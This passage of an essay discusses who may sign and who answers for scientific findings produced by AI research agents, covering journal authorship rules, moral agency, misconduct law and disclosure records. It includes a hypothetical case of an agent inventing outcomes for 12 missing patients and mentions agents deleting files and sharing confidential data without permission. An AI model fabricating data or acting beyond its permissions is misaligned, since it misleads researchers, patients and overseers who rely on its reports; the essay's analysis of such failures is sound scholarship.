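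- **Untested results start to count as findings.** This is a particular risk when the agent produces hypotheses faster than the laboratory can test them.

A team can also test its reviewers by planting a few errors in a copy of a report. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would have about a 3 percent chance of missing all five in a copy with five planted errors. If a reviewer approves the copy without finding any of the planted errors, the team should not rely much on that reviewer's other approvals.

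## Who may sign a paper whose findings came from AI

A reviewer who approves an agent's report answers mainly to her own team. Once the team publishes the finding, strangers rely on it too, and they look at the names on the paper to see who deserves credit and who will answer for mistakes. Authorship assigns both credit and responsibility, which works well when the people who made a discovery can also answer for it. Suppose the biologist's agent found the gene, analysed the tumours and drafted the paper. The agent did most of the work that normally earns credit, but only the biologist can answer for the paper.

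### The four criteria

Many journals use a definition of authorship from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. The author contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The author wrote part of the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
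3. The author approved the final version.
4. The author agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The biologist's agent easily meets the first criterion. It chose the method, ran the analysis and picked out the gene, and a doctoral student who had done the same would expect to be an author. It also meets the second criterion, because it wrote the draft.

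The third is harder. The agent can produce a sentence approving the final version, but Resnik and colleagues argue that only someone who can make informed choices based on their own values can give valid consent to publication. Also, if the biologist asked ten copies of the agent to approve the paper and two refused, it would be unclear whether "the agent" had approved it.

The agent can do some of what the fourth criterion involves. If a reader asks why 30 tumours are missing, the agent can search its logs, rerun the analysis and draft a correction. But somebody has to keep it running and pass on the question. It also has no job, grant or reputation to lose if the question goes unanswered.

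ICMJE tells authors not to list any AI system as an author, so editors don't have to assess each system. Journals normally thank a person who falls short of the authorship criteria in the acknowledgements, and ICMJE advises editors to require that person's written permission, since readers may take an acknowledgement to mean that the person endorses the conclusions. By contrast, authors who used AI to analyse data describe this in the methods section, and mention AI in the acknowledgements only if it helped with writing.

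Under the fourth criterion, authors should be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in the integrity of one another's work, but they don't each have to understand everything in the paper. A team like Hardwig's 99 physicists could meet that standard. The biologist can't meet it by saying that the agent was responsible for the statistics, because a reader with a question about them would have nobody to ask. She could meet it by recruiting a statistician to audit the code and join the paper as the author responsible for the statistics.

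### From ChatGPT's first credits to the present rule

The ban on AI authors dates from early 2023. *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) found four articles and preprints that credited ChatGPT or an earlier model, GPT-3, as an author. One was a preprint on medical education with 12 authors, including ChatGPT. Another was an editorial in a nursing journal, whose editor said the credit was a mistake. Two journals peer-reviewed the GPT-3 paper. The first rejected it, and the second accepted it with GPT-3 as an author.

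In *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*, Nature (2023) announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors must be accountable for their work and AI tools cannot be. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, took the same position on 13 February and added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) adopted a similar rule later that year.

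In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, Section V, to its recommendations. Under its general principles, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list AI as an author or cite it as one. *Use of AI by Authors* applies to chatbots and "other AI-assisted tools", a phrase broad enough to include research agents. ICMJE explains there that these tools cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it holds humans responsible for everything they submit.

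Most publishers and scientific journals now prohibit AI authors, according to Resnik and colleagues, who cite a 2026 content analysis of journal policies by Charbonneau and Zhang. The rule extends beyond medicine. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement (*Use of Artificial Intelligence*), and the publisher Springer Nature does not permit giving authorship to an AI system.

A few venues have tried accepting AI systems as authors. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. Its organisers meant it as an experiment in AI-led research, so it doesn't show that ordinary journals are changing their policies on AI authorship.

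### Causal and moral agency

The editors base the ban on accountability, but their rules barely explain why an AI system can't be accountable. Resnik and colleagues try to explain this by distinguishing causal agents from moral agents. A causal agent can make things happen, as an AI research agent clearly can. A moral agent can act on moral choices. Someone is morally responsible for something only if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty.

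Like Peters, they use the example of a three-year-old who damages someone's property. The child caused the damage but can't yet make decisions based on moral principles, so only the parent, who had a duty to supervise, can be morally responsible. On this view, the biologist is responsible for what her agent does roughly as the parent is for what the child does.

Resnik and colleagues argue that a moral choice requires understanding one's duty and being motivated from within to do it. An agent trained not to invent data might never do so, but that would not mean it understood why inventing data is wrong or cared about it. They think present systems lack both the understanding and the motivation, because there is too little evidence that these systems have the necessary properties, such as a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions like guilt and shame.

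They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency. The list is the most vulnerable part of their argument, because it isn't obvious that someone needs a body or a capacity for shame to answer for a statistical analysis.

The ban can rest on the simpler requirement that an author be someone whom others can question and who bears some of the consequences if the answers are bad. A developer can update or withdraw a model at any time, and if a journal banned an agent from publishing, the consequences would fall on its users. A philosopher who thinks agents have some moral agency could still accept this argument.

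### Objections to the ban

One of the five objections Resnik and colleagues consider is that some papers might have no eligible author. They attribute it to *Authorship Schmauthorship*, a 2026 preprint by Earp, Guernon and Porsdam Mann. An agent that did almost everything could not take responsibility for the paper, and a person who had only read the draft and suggested small changes would not have contributed enough to sign it. One might then name the agent as the author and thank the person in the acknowledgements.

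Resnik and colleagues answer that the person should contribute more. Ideally, people would take part from the start and in each important decision. If they did not, someone could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose a different interpretation.

Doing extra work to qualify as an author is reasonable when the finding needed that work anyway. It is less convincing when someone adds a paragraph of interpretation just to earn a place on the paper. A journal could instead name that person as a guarantor, who takes responsibility for the integrity of the whole work, including parts she did not do. Readers would then know whom to ask without being led to think she made the discovery.

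Other critics, including Neil Levy in his 2024 paper *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, reject the responsibility requirement. Jenkins and Lin had argued in 2023 that authorship standards should change as AI systems make important contributions. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone must answer for irreproducible data, flawed analyses and faked images, which can harm patients and the public as well as science. They compare an AI agent to a car's fuel pump. A mechanic may say a failed pump was "responsible" for a breakdown, but the sensible response is to repair or replace the pump, not to blame it.

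Their reply shows that every paper needs someone accountable, but not that every author must be. If a paper named both the biologist and her agent as authors, the biologist could still answer questions. Journals also list authors who died before publication and can't answer anything.

A better reason to require every author to take responsibility is that authors divide the work. If the agent were listed as an author, readers would assume it was answerable for the part it did, and the biologist could use that as an excuse for not having checked that part. A scientist who has died can no longer answer for her part either, but she could take responsibility for it when she did the work.

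Another objection, made by critics such as Puche and Sultan (2026), is that a ban on AI authors makes little sense if nobody can reliably tell human-written from AI-generated text. Luciano Floridi (2026) proposes that journals ask who is answerable for a text instead of who or what produced it. Resnik and colleagues say this approach could allow journals to name AI systems as authors while people remain answerable.

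They reply that editors could never reliably detect paid ghostwriting either, and that this did not make it acceptable. The reply seems right about the rule but leaves open how to enforce it. Floridi's emphasis on answerability also gives journals little reason to list an AI system as an author, because if readers mainly need to know who is answerable, they can already learn that from the human names.

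Resnik and colleagues say we should treat AI systems according to what they are like now, though they do not rule out that systems will soon become moral agents, as some people expect. An eight-year-old will probably be an adult in ten years, but that is no reason to let the child vote today. The researchers also think the obstacles to moral agency are partly philosophical, since we would need to understand consciousness much better to know whether a system had become a moral agent.

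Publishers have sometimes worded the rule against AI authorship as provisional. An earlier Springer Nature policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, said that language models "do not currently satisfy" its authorship criteria. The publisher's present guidance says that AI is a tool and cannot be held accountable. The older wording was more careful because it allowed for a change in the facts, but neither version specifies what a system would have to do to qualify.

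The last objection is legal. US courts have recognised corporations as legal persons for more than a century, and a legislature or court could give AI systems a similar status without any advance in technology. Resnik and colleagues expect companies to press for this, because it could shift liability away from the firms that sell or use agents.

One objection to basing authorship on legal personhood is that legal status does not settle an ethical question. Corporations can own patents but can't be inventors under US patent law. US authorities have also so far refused to grant patents or copyrights to AI systems. Legal personhood would weaken COPE's secondary argument, since an AI system that was a legal person might be able to sign a copyright agreement. But it would not meet the main demand for accountability. It could even make companies less accountable if they let an agent with no money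 of its own take the blame.

### When the main ideas came from AI

The "no eligible authors" problem has now arisen in practice. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solves a decades-old problem in computer science. It shows how to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists already had an algorithm that did this by making random choices, and another that made no random choices but took very slightly more than proportional time.

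Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes a paper as saying that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

The ICMJE criteria were written for medical journals and don't bind these authors, but they are a useful test.

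| Criterion | The AI model | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Yes, it produced the main ideas | Yes if checking and simplifying a proof counts, doubtful if only the main ideas do |
| Writing or critical review | Probably, since the authors had its work to revise | Yes |
| Final approval | No, if approval requires valid consent | Yes |
| Accountability | No | Yes, and they have checked the proof they answer for |

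On a strict reading of the four criteria, nobody qualifies as an author, because the model fails the last two and the three researchers arguably fail the first. On a more generous reading, the researchers meet all four.

The generous reading seems better. Simplifying a difficult proof takes mathematical skill and gives readers some of the understanding that De Toffoli and Duede found missing from the Riemann proof. If mathematicians adopt Sanderson's proposal for crediting explanations, the contribution by Khanna and his colleagues will count as substantial, though readers would normally infer a different one from the names on such a paper.

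Resnik and colleagues regard human work added late in a project as less than ideal. This worry is reasonable for the biologist's tumour study, where an early decision about which patients to include could spoil all the later work. It applies less to a proof, because people can check every step of the finished argument, and a bad choice along the way does no harm if the final version is valid.

Other editorial rules treat the case differently. COPE's statement makes authors fully responsible for their paper, including the parts an AI tool produced, but sets no minimum for how much they must have contributed, so the three researchers easily satisfy the statement. In *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, the Council of Science Editors notes growing concern that the four ICMJE criteria do not suit every discipline.

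Springer Nature's requirements are harder to satisfy. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* lets AI contribute new intellectual content if people verify it, oversee the work and disclose what the AI did. It forbids authors to present AI-generated analyses or conclusions as their own, which Khanna and his colleagues were careful not to do. But it also restricts authorship to "humans who oversee and contribute intellectually" and says that AI must not determine conclusions. The guidance does not clearly settle whether an editor should accept the paper because of the verification or object that the AI had determined the conclusion before the verification began.

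*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another November paper on algorithms for networks, lists only people as authors and acknowledges that AI models helped with some of its proofs and with the writing. A reader could not tell from the names alone that AI had assisted with this paper and supplied the main ideas of the other. A hiring committee that counted both as ordinary discoveries would misjudge what the authors had done, even though both teams had been open about using AI.

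### Credit and the Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to settle some of these questions a few months earlier. A working group of 16 people, mostly mathematicians and scholars who study mathematics, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

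According to the Declaration, one value of mathematics is that results have specific authors, who take credit for discovering them and responsibility for their correctness. It recommends that both the credit and the responsibility stay with humans. When mathematicians use automated techniques in published work, the human authors alone are responsible for the arguments, results and citations.

Khanna and his colleagues follow the recommendation on responsibility. Credit is more awkward, because they decline to claim the main ideas, while the Declaration says credit should not go to automated systems. Its signatories could reply that the credit belongs to the many mathematicians whose published work the model learned from. The Declaration says AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. It also asks authors to try to find and credit the sources that made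 a result possible, and to say so if they can't.

Crediting a result to earlier mathematicians is fair when a model has reused their technique without citing it. It is less helpful when the model has combined old ideas in a way that nobody had managed in decades. The mathematicians deserve credit for those ideas, as they would if a person had combined them, but none of them found the solution. It is most accurate to report that the model produced the main ideas in the solution. This need not make the model an author or suggest that it deserves praise, just as astronomers can say that a telescope detected a comet without praising the telescope.

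Listing as authors only those who vouch for a paper, and describing separately who or what produced each part, removes much of the pressure to name AI systems as authors. The drawback is that universities and funders still use authorship to decide who gets jobs and money, and they may not read the description.

### When people cannot verify the work either

Khanna and his colleagues could sign with confidence because they had checked the proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human seemed to have understood any of the proofs. Only some of the proofs had Lean certificates.

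One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. If an expert on this problem can't follow the argument unaided at first, few other people could sign the paper as ordinary authors and expect to defend it.

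Aaronson thinks Lean certificates establish correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. With such a certificate, someone who has confirmed that the formal statement is right and has run the checks can sign for the theorem without having followed the proof. Levent Alpöge did something close to this with the Riemann hypothesis, and his months of guiding Claude were plausibly a substantial contribution.

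Signing on this basis is compatible with the fourth ICMJE criterion, which requires an author to make sure that questions about accuracy are investigated and resolved, but not to answer each one from memory. If someone doubted a step of the Riemann proof, Alpöge could point to the kernels that had accepted it and to the logs of people who repeated the checks. He could not explain why the step was a good idea, but that question is about understanding, not accuracy.

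Someone who also signs a written version of the proof needs another basis for vouching for it, because the text may differ from what Lean checked, as it did in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. The Leiden Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. A human description would help most with the written version, because whoever wrote the description would have to work out the argument.

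Nobody can responsibly sign for the theorem without a certificate or a careful reading of the argument. A person can still publish the text and answer for a more modest claim, such as that a named model produced the argument on a certain date and nobody has checked it. This may be worth doing because other mathematicians can then look for mistakes. If the signatories called the text a proof, they would be asking those mathematicians to rely on something they themselves have no good reason to believe.

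The biologist can't get her finding certified, so her claims have to depend on what she and her co-authors have checked. If a statistician has audited the code and the prediction has held up in new patients, they can report that high activity in the gene predicts resistance. If nobody has tested whether the gene causes the resistance, they can describe the causal link as the agent's hypothesis. If she has only the agent's report, she can sign a paper about what the agent produced, but not one that announces a discovery about cancer.

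## Who answers when an AI-generated finding is wrong

Suppose the biologist signs a paper reporting that high activity in the gene predicts resistance, and a reader later discovers that some of the patients in it never existed. The reader knows whom to write to. But what the biologist owes the reader, and whether she deserves blame, depends on what we mean by responsibility. The word covers at least four duties:

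1. Overseeing the work, which means directing the agent and checking its output before anyone relies on it.
2. Explaining the work, including how the error happened.
3. Correcting the record, by asking the journal for a correction or retraction and warning people who have used the result.
4. Bearing blame, which can mean criticism, sanctions or costs.

One person need not have all four. An editor can retract a paper without being able to explain what went wrong, and a vendor's engineer might explain an error in a study she never oversaw.

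Resnik and colleagues assign all four to the scientists who use research agents. They want scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student, expecting mistakes and giving criticism throughout the project. After publication, scientists should answer questions, share data and code, correct errors and respond to allegations of misconduct.

Resnik and colleagues argue against sacrificing rigour for efficiency, in response to the objection that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an agent designed to work alone. They point out that AI agents have deleted files and shared confidential information without permission. They accept that some routine work, such as carbon dating, may become highly automated. Close supervision also matters less for a proof that people can check afterwards.

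### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns may follow rules that nobody gave it or could have foreseen. Matthias argued that blaming the maker or the user would then be unfair, and since blaming the machine makes no sense either, there is nobody left to blame.

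*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald, 2026) applies three conditions for responsibility: causal control over an outcome, a moral or legal duty concerning it, and the capacity to be held responsible. These are much the same conditions as in the argument against AI authors.

Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald imagine an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can support but ignores heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. The system lacks the capacity to be held responsible, but the people who were supposed to review its work could have noticed the omission and had a duty to look for it. Its developers and the company that sold it may also be responsible. They conclude that assigning responsibility can be complicated but is possible.

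Their example is fairly easy, because any competent engineer would ask about snow. The gap is more serious when careful reviewers could not have found the error. They did their duty to check but had little real control over the outcome, so it may be unfair to blame any of them.

Even when nobody is at fault for an error, someone can still investigate it and correct the paper. A laboratory can assign this work before the project starts, but it can't judge who deserves blame until it knows what people did.

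### Five ways to divide the duties

The simplest rule is that every author answers for everything, so no one can escape responsibility by saying that the mistake was in someone else's part. But *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) considers the rule unrealistic for many teams, because authors often lack the expertise to judge one another's work. The rule may also weaken oversight. If ten authors are all responsible for checking the agent's data, each may assume that another has done it.

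Kiermer and colleagues recommend that each author answer for their own contribution. Some authors must also make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, and the answers documented. At least one person should be responsible for the quality and integrity of the whole.

This arrangement is more realistic, but it could still leave no one responsible for the agent's work. A researcher who started the agent might say she only ran it, while the statistician might say he only advised on the method. The team therefore has to decide who oversees the agent, preferably at the start. Kiermer and colleagues found that only 59 of 145 authorship guidelines from US research universities told prospective authors to meet and discuss what they expected of one another.

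In 1997, Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed replacing authors with "contributors". A paper would state what each contributor had done, and some contributors would act as guarantors of the whole work. Readers would then know whom to ask. But a guarantor who can't read an AI agent's code can only promise that someone will investigate a problem. Kiermer and colleagues worry that contributors would carry responsibility without getting credit.

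Developers could share liability. Only they can repair their models, and having to pay for errors would give them a reason to test updates and warn users. But they have not seen the biologist's data and can't retract her paper, and compensation after an error does not replace checking the work beforehand.

Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research* that US universities' guidance generally holds individual researchers accountable for any lapses. Under federal regulations (eCFR), institutions also share responsibility with the health department for the integrity of the research the department funds.

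Finally, an outside certifier can vouch for one property of a finding. The Lean community did this for the Riemann proof, and a statistician could do it for the biologist's code by confirming that it performs the analysis the paper describes. The statistician would have to explain and correct any mistake in that check, but would not answer for the hospital's records or the claim about resistance. A certificate therefore works best when a guarantor answers for everything it leaves out.

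### Must scientists answer for an agent's fabrication?

Resnik and colleagues say that if an AI agent invents data or plagiarises text, the human scientist should be held morally responsible and may also be legally liable. They sympathise with the objection that this may seem harsh, since we do not usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. But they reply that the alternative is to hold nobody responsible, which they consider morally indefensible.

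The reply gives a good reason to make someone investigate and correct the error. It gives a weaker reason to blame anyone, because bad things can happen without anyone being at fault.

A better answer to the comparison with students is that an agent can't take a share of the blame. When a student invents data, the professor escapes much of the blame because the student knew it was wrong. The professor can also normally assume that a student is honest, whereas anyone who uses an agent should know that such systems sometimes make things up. This justifies blaming a scientist who did not check the agent's data, but not one who checked carefully and still missed the invented data.

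Supervisors can also be at fault when someone else invents data. The legal briefing *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* discusses a 2018 case, *ORI v. Kreipke*, in which a judge said that a lead researcher or author can be liable for recklessly permitting false material.

### When is an AI error research misconduct?

The main US rule on misconduct in health research is *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It covers research supported by agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026.

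The rule defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. A finding of misconduct has three requirements:

- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence shows that the allegation is more likely true than not.

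A researcher who tells an agent to invent patients acts intentionally, and one who realises that the agent has invented patients but publishes the results anyway acts at least knowingly. The HHS rule defines acting recklessly as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". When HHS was drafting the rule, several commenters asked for examples to distinguish careless from reckless supervision. HHS made the definition more specific but added no examples to it.

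In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue that using AI output without checking it is reckless. Researchers know these tools invent facts and citations, so anyone who does not check is indifferent to the risk.

This is persuasive when nobody has looked at the output, but harder to apply when somebody has checked it poorly. In an earlier paper, *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, Resnik and Hosseini said that someone who used ChatGPT to write a paper "without carefully checking" it could be liable. That wording seems too broad, because a researcher who checks badly may be careless without being indifferent.

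The definition also does not say who has to know about a "known risk." Most researchers have heard that chatbots invent citations, but a researcher might still claim she did not know an agent could invent patients. This excuse becomes less believable as reports of such errors accumulate.

In the survey of researchers who write code, only about a fifth of the accounts mentioned reading the code that AI had produced, so she might also say that she followed common practice. That would be a weak defence if the practice broke professional codes, because HHS defines accepted practices by its own rules, funders' policies and professional codes or norms.

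Recklessness alone is not misconduct. A researcher who publishes an agent's report unread takes a foolish risk, but if the data turn out to be genuine, she has not fabricated anything. The same is true if the agent used real data but chose an unsuitable statistical test, though the finding may be wrong and she may deserve criticism for it.

Whether an invented citation counts as misconduct depends on how the paper uses it. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review in which five of 100 articles report a particular side effect of a drug, but AI has invented all five. Those articles are the review's data, so the researcher has fabricated data. In most other papers, an invented citation is poor scholarship but not misconduct. HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) made a similar distinction in guidance it released on 14 August 2026, according to the consultancy Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge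 Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*. Under the guidance, disclosing the use of AI does not rule out a finding of misconduct.

NIH (2026) likewise warns that reckless use of AI may amount to misconduct if it departs from accepted research practices. ORI does not require institutions to have policies on generative AI, but says that such policies may help the committees that judge allegations.

Another difficulty, according to Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald, is that people could call every mistake an AI system makes an honest error, because the system has no intentions of the relevant kind. The rule avoids this problem if committees ask what the researcher knew and did. Clear standards would make that easier. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, expects these tools to increase unintentional fabrication and argues for setting standards in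 advance. If a laboratory's policy required someone to compare every patient with the hospital's list, a committee could ask whether anyone had done so.

### What recent cases show

Published misconduct findings offer little guidance on AI. ORI reported only two in 2025, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. The first of 2026 concerned a former cancer researcher at the University of Oklahoma who falsified data in two grant applications, acting "intentionally and knowingly" according to ORI's *Case Summary*. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s first finding of 2026* (2026) reports that for three years he may take part in federally funded research only under supervision.

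In March, ORI sanctioned a former Mount Sinai postdoctoral researcher for intentionally falsifying images in a manuscript and reporting the results in two grant updates (Retraction Watch, *Former Mount Sinai postdoc falsified images in grant updates, ORI says*, 2026). ORI attributed the falsification in both cases to a person's deliberate acts, so neither case tests the argument about unchecked AI output.

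Resnik and Hosseini note that misconduct findings based on recklessness alone are rare. In October 2026, Resnik and colleagues wrote that charging a scientist with misconduct for an AI agent's actions would be unprecedented, and they called for clear guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use. The small number of misconduct findings does not show that such errors are rare, because some investigations end without a finding and others close for different reasons, as a former ORI director told The Scientist.

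A journal can retract a paper and correct the record without establishing whether its authors were reckless. Resnik and Hosseini mention a study that *PLOS ONE* retracted, in which AI had invented 18 of the 76 citations.

### Working through a case of invented data

Suppose the biologist, a professor, tests her prediction on 40 new patients, and a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory runs the agent. The hospital never sends the records of 12 patients, and the agent invents outcomes for them. It reports that 26 of the 40, or 65 percent, did not respond to the drug, exactly as predicted. Among the 28 patients whose records arrived, only 15, or 54 percent, did not respond.

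The postdoc reads the agent's summary but does not check the agent's patient list against the hospital's. The professor asks whether the data look all right, and both of them sign the paper. They tested the agent in the spring, but the vendor updated its model in the summer. Reviewers read the paper without seeing the data, and the journal accepts it.

| Scheme | Who oversees | Who explains | Who corrects | Who bears blame |
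|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every author answers for everything | Both authors, at every step | Both authors | Both authors | Both authors, for the whole error |
| Each answers for a part, and someone for the whole | The postdoc for the agent's run, the professor for the project | The postdoc, while the professor makes sure that questions get answers | The professor | The postdoc for not comparing the lists, the professor for not making sure that someone had |
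| Named guarantor | The professor, as guarantor | The professor, with the postdoc's help | The professor | The professor for the whole, the postdoc for her part |
| Shared liability for the developer | The authors for the study, the vendor for testing its update | The authors for the study, the vendor for the change to the model | The authors for the paper, the vendor by warning other users | The authors and the vendor, according to their share of the fault |
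| Outside certifier of the code | The certifier, for the code only | The certifier, for the code only | The certifier, if the certificate is wrong | The certifier, only for a faulty check of the code |

It seems fairest here for each author to answer for their own part of the work, and for the professor to answer for the whole as well. Both authors meet the three conditions for responsibility, because either could have prevented the error by having someone compare two lists, and both had a duty to make sure this was done. The postdoc was closer to the data, but the professor's vague question was a weak check. Holding every author responsible for everything would ignore the difference between their roles.

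The vendor's share is harder to decide. Its update may have made the agent more likely to fill gaps with invented data, and a company can pay compensation. But the vendor is at fault only if it failed in a duty, such as testing the update properly or telling customers what had changed. A certifier who had correctly approved the code would not be to blame, because the code could analyse the invented outcomes correctly.

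None of the schemes covers the journal's role in much detail. The journal has to publish the correction or retraction, since the authors can only ask for one. It would deserve some blame if it had promised readers that it checked the data, but it did not cause the fabrication and may have had no reason to suspect it.

The misconduct rule is narrower. The postdoc was probably reckless if she knew that the agent sometimes filled gaps in data and she did not care whether it had done so here. The case against her would be much weaker if she had checked five randomly chosen patients against the hospital's records and found all five there. That check would miss all 12 invented patients about 15 percent of the time, so she could have missed them by bad luck. The professor would be reckless if, for instance, the postdoc had warned her about the missing records and the professor had told her to submit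 the paper anyway.

Neither the agent nor the vendor could be the accused, because the rule defines a respondent as an individual. The university would have to prove misconduct and would need to know what the postdoc had seen. Ankura points out that prompts, chat histories and other AI records may be spread across personal devices and the systems of outside companies, where investigators could struggle to recover them.

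### Tracking agents that keep changing

To establish whether the summer update contributed to the error, investigators would need to know which version the postdoc used and how the earlier one behaved. Resnik and colleagues propose giving each agent a tracking number, which could help. It would resemble an ORCID number, which identifies an individual researcher, and would link the agent to every publication it helped produce without making it an author.

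The number would be much less useful if it stayed the same when the agent changed. Suppose laboratories report invented data in 2 of 200 runs before an update and in 10 of 50 runs after it. Under a single number, the record would show 12 bad runs in 250, or about 5 percent, which would hide the increase from 1 percent to 20 percent.

Giving every update a new number would reveal the increase, but each version would start with no track record, and the vendor might replace it before anyone had gathered enough evidence. Resnik and colleagues compare this difficulty to the philosophical problem of when something that changes is still the same thing, and leave it unsolved.

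The number could have one part for the product and another for the version, as software releases often do. Researchers could then combine the records of different versions if tests showed that the versions behaved alike. Vendors would have to announce every change, including small ones that users might not notice. Laboratories would also need to record the agent's settings and the tools it could use, since differences in these might give two teams different results from the same version.

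The professor's laboratory could have used such a number before anything went wrong. If it had repeated its spring test when the version changed, and included a few missing records, it might have discovered before the study began that the agent invented patients.

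## What to disclose and what journals and repositories admit

In the example of the 12 invented patients, neither author had compared the agent's list with the hospital's. Reviewers could not have learned this from the paper, even if it had mentioned that the authors used AI. To decide how far to rely on an AI-assisted finding, a reader needs to know what the AI system did, what people checked and how, and what nobody checked.

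The method of checking matters because "we verified the patient data" could mean that someone compared the data for all 40 patients with the hospital's records, or for only five. Readers will find it hardest to work out what nobody checked, since authors have little reason to mention checks they skipped.

### What editors and the European Commission ask for

ICMJE says journals should require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper, and to explain how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should also review AI output carefully and not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failure to disclose AI use may require a correction and, in some circumstances, count as misconduct.

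This section requires authors to check AI output but not to report how they checked it. The biologist could write that an AI agent analysed the gene-activity data and drafted the paper. That sentence would be true whether a statistician had audited every line of code or the biologist had read only the agent's summary.

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth version, are broader but not binding. They address universities and funders as well as researchers, and a journal's or funder's specific rules take precedence over them. The Commission wants researchers to first ask whether AI is the best tool for the task. It considers disclosure necessary for trust and holds researchers and their institutions accountable. It also wants institutions to consider proportionality when they adapt the guidelines, so a laboratory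 need not treat a grammar check like an AI-designed experiment.

### Keeping a record during the work

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (PLOS Biology, 2026), Trattner argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, so Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, which would let others check those choices.

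Suppose the biologist's agent suggested ten genes and she pursued one. Her paper would probably discuss only that gene, but a record could show the other nine and her reasons for dropping them. If she tried to reconstruct those reasons a year later, she might remember them as better than they were. The agent could also offer an explanation, but it might merely fit the result.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a more formal scheme. It describes each claim, g, in four ways:

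- **O(g)** is how much of the work an AI system carried out, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
- **V(g)** is 1 if people have completed the checks that the claim requires, and 0 if they have not.
- **P(g)** is 1 if the authors present the claim as scientifically warranted, and 0 if they do not.
- **R(g)** is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it that way.

Their main rule is that P(g) can be 1 only if V(g) is 1 and R(g) contains at least one person. O(g) makes no difference, so a claim produced entirely by AI must meet the same conditions as one produced entirely by people.

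A claim can fail its checks even when all of them have been completed. If the biologist's statistician examines the causal claim and finds that the data cannot support it, V(g) is 1, but the authors should not present the claim as warranted. They could replace it with a weaker claim, which would need its own checks, or report a mixed result, provided they make the uncertainty clear.

One weakness of the scheme is that V(g) can only be 0 or 1. Without an agreed number of patients to compare with the hospital's records, one team might enter 1 after checking five and another only after checking all 40. Stoyanov and Ilieva suggest adding a measure of verification quality in future. Until then, a sentence about what the team checked is more useful to readers than the number.

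The scheme is also demanding for the people in R(g), who must understand the essential chain of evidence and reasoning behind a claim. If that chain must include the whole mathematical argument, nobody could yet present the Riemann hypothesis as proved. That seems too strict, given how many people repeated the checks.

Stoyanov and Ilieva propose that researchers keep an "epistemic record" with four parts: what the AI contributed; what people verified; how they assessed the result and who took responsibility; and which systems they used. For complicated reasoning, the AI system would write down its main steps as it worked. The lead researcher would then follow them in order and ask for more detail wherever one step did not clearly lead to the next.

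The biologist would also ask where the ideas came from, because another scientist might have given the same AI system an unpublished idea that later influenced its answer. She could not investigate this herself, so Stoyanov and Ilieva would let her refer the question to the model's provider or an independent auditor.

### A sample record

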